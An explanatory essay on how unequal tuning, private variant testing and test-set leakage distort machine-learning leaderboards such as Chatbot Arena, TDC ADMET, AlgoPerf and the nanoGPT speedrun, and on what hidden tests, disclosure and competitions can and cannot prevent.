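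*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the effect of testing several variants of a model and keeping the best score, using variants with an average rating of 1,200. In the paper's text, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The objection is sound, since doubling the spread would double the gain.

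Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within normal noise. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and identical models would typically finish about 12 points apart. But a company that can keep the higher score benefits from this noise. Each variant receives its own votes, so the variants' errors are nearly independent. With standard errors of about 11 points, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

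By LMArena's own estimate, the inflation is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it falls towards zero as new votes arrive. It falls more slowly if the old votes still count. In that case, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves 60% of the inflation, or nearly 7 points.

LMArena's estimate includes only luck, while the simulation also includes real differences between variants. LMArena argues that private testing benefits users by helping companies find their best models. That is a reasonable defence if the leaderboard is meant to help people choose a chatbot. But anyone using it to compare companies' training methods may be comparing the best of 27 variants with a smaller lab's only variant.

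Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This looks like benchmark overfitting, but LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain on the real site could differ.

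Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It planned to state this more clearly. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it also planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Readers could see from the label that the score might partly reflect luck, but LMArena's plans did not include limiting the number of variants or publishing withdrawn scores.

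A highly rated model may not be available to the public. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the version of Llama 4 with the high Arena ranking was not the one that Meta released.

### A test-tuned model on 22 drug-property leaderboards

Chatbot Arena at least collects new votes, but the Therapeutics Data Commons, a platform for drug-discovery benchmarks, runs 22 leaderboards with fixed test sets that anyone can download. They cover *ADMET* properties, which describe how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic.

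Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, measured how much tuning on these test sets could raise one model's scores. Most of the team work for Receptor.AI, a company with its own ADMET models. They took a model that combines many decision trees, chose which molecular features it should use, and tuned its hyperparameters. For the honest version, they made these choices by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, and for the other, they made them on the test data.

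The test-tuned version reached the top three on 10 of the 22 leaderboards and came first on five. The version not tuned on the test set reached the top three on two. The table shows some of the largest changes and two cases where test tuning didn't help. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Property | Honest score | Honest rank | Test-tuned score | Test-tuned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | 0.860 | 16 | 0.942 | 2 |
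| Clearance by liver microsomes | 0.554 | 14 | 0.631 | 1 |
| Genetic mutations (Ames test) | 0.842 | 10 | 0.872 | 1 |
| Bioavailability | 0.674 | 21 | 0.715 | 21 |
| Volume of distribution | 0.495 | 11 | 0.491 | 13 |

The comparison slightly favours both versions because Koleiev and colleagues report each one's best rank from three stages of tuning, so even the honest ranks involve a small amount of selection on test scores. The difference between 10 and two is much too large for that selection to explain.

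They also found that real entrants had accidentally tuned on test data. One developer's code split the data again before tuning, which put some official test molecules into the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split, one of the developer's models fell from first to third on its leaderboard, and another fell from second to eighth. The problem is common in neighbouring fields too. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026) reports leakage in 23 of 32 methods that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. In three prominent ones, the code kept whichever version of the model scored best on the test set during training.

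Tuning on the test set doesn't explain all the high ranks on the ADMET leaderboards. The MapLight model ranked in the top three on 17 of them using the same set of features for every property. Koleiev and colleagues reproduced most of its results, and their deliberately overfitted model was less consistent. Tuning on the test set makes it easier to get a single first place than to do well on many benchmarks with the same features.

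### What each tuning rule measures

A leaderboard can require one configuration for every dataset. Its ranking then shows which method works best for someone who can't tune it. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, has a "self-tuning" track of this kind. Entrants try to reach target scores as quickly as possible on several *workloads*, each a combination of a dataset and a network. They may adapt the batch size (the number of examples per training step) to each workload. An algorithm may also adjust other settings during training, but the time this takes is counted as part of its training time.

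Another option is to set a fixed budget of tuning trials for each dataset. The leaderboard then shows which method is best for someone who can run that many trials. In AlgoPerf's "external tuning" track, each entrant submits one range of settings for all the workloads. The organisers try five configurations from this range on each workload and count the fastest successful one. TabArena also sets a fixed budget, but a larger one of 200 random configurations per model.

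*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition under both rules. The Distributed Shampoo algorithm won the five-trial track, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track. The organisers also scored the self-tuning winner under the five-trial rules, where it would have come eighth. It was still about 10% faster than the five-trial baseline on the seven workloads that both completed. Scoring an entry on a machine with eight graphics processors took about 3,469 hours under the five-trial rule and about 1,847 under the self-tuning rule.

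Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* how the choice of rule can change the winner. They tried 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on nine workloads. A configuration's score on a workload is the time allowed divided by the time it needed, or was projected to need, to reach the target, so a higher score means faster training. The table gives the average score over the workloads.

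| Algorithm | Settings tuned | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each workload | Share kept by the single configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

NAdamW was slightly ahead when each algorithm used one configuration for all nine workloads, but Muon was far ahead when each was tuned separately for each workload. With up to five trials, DiLoCo had the highest expected score, because only 1% of its configurations performed very badly on average, compared with at least 70% for each of the others. These figures depend on the range of settings searched for each algorithm. The best single configuration was chosen using results on these nine workloads, so it could score lower on a new one.

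Even when all entries follow the same rule, a leaderboard ranks submissions rather than methods. Two versions of Muon scored 0.28 and 0.42 on the 2026 self-tuning leaderboard. When the researchers changed one part at a time, switching software and dividing the work between processors added 0.03, while replacing the settings added 0.11. The second-placed entry was labeled AdEMAMix, but its settings almost switched off the feature that distinguishes AdEMAMix from the older algorithm AdamW.

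The third option is to rank each entrant's best result, regardless of how much tuning or computing it took. The nanoGPT speedrun does this. On its optimiser track, entrants try to train a small language model to a target loss in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI coding agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 GPU-hours, and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The record is valid under the track's rules, but it doesn't show that the agents' ideas were better than those of a person who could do only 50 runs.

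Scores for agent harnesses often come from best-effort tuning too. For example, the DarwinX score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from a search on the benchmark's own tasks. If a leaderboard lists such a score beside one from a harness that was never tuned on those tasks, the gap is partly due to the difference in search.

### What the remedies prevent and what they cost

A hidden final test set that each entrant can use only once prevents direct tuning on the test answers, but one entrant can still tune much more than another on other data. For instance, *PMO-Dock*, as described by Simonyan and colleagues, permits unlimited tuning on its 11 validation tasks and reserves 14 others for the final evaluation.

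A hidden test set protects less and less against overfitting if entrants can keep submitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. A mechanism like the Ladder would slow the overfitting by publishing only clear improvements in score.

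Hidden tests can also take a lot of resources. The first AlgoPerf competition included six held-out variants of its workloads, which the organisers could create only after entrants had frozen their submissions. Removing the variants from the scoring made only two entries swap places. In 2025, Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore proposed replacing them with one or two ordinary workloads. But the variants may still have been useful, because entrants who knew there would be hidden variants may have avoided overfitting.

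Running submitted models centrally prevents errors and tricks in how entrants calculate their own scores. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* describes a leaderboard for Tox21, a toxicity benchmark, that sends 647 test compounds to each entrant's model and scores the predictions itself. Koleiev and colleagues want entrants to submit the model itself with everything needed to run it, and want organisers to label each version of the data. This would make results easier to reproduce, but organisers would have to maintain and pay for the system.

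Disclosing the number of trials takes almost no effort. It doesn't prevent unequal tuning, but it lets readers see that one score is the best of 500 and another the best of five. Publishing all the trial scores is better still, because readers can then calculate the expected best score for a number of trials they choose. However, organisers can't easily check the count. Developers may forget early experiments, and settings copied from another paper already reflect that paper's tuning. Voluntary disclosure has also worked poorly. Card and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported every detail on their recommended list.

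A shared harness lets a leaderboard compare the language models alone, but it may suit some models better than others. In the terms of Google's guide, the harness becomes a fixed hyperparameter, and the ranking may not hold with a different harness. Making shared code fair also takes a lot of work. During AlgoPerf's development, the same workloads could differ in speed by up to 60% between two software frameworks until the organisers improved the slower versions.

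Competitions on new data go furthest in preventing contamination and long-term reuse of test items. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat test data as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that standard, the Tox21 system leaks its test compounds to entrants at the first evaluation. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, accept the main drawback of their proposal, which is that nobody can later repeat exactly the same test if every evaluation needs new tasks.

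New data can still contain accidental clues. In a Kaggle competition on detecting artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so entrants could predict the labels from the file timestamps.

A competition doesn't equalise the entrants' resources either. *A computational community blind challenge on pan-coronavirus drug discovery data* describes a competition that tested methods on previously undisclosed laboratory results, so entrants couldn't tune on published answers. But *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* reports that in the Polaris Antiviral ADME challenge, a team that trained only on public data came second of 39, behind a model that used proprietary data. The result shows which system predicted best, but not which method would have won if both teams had used the same data.
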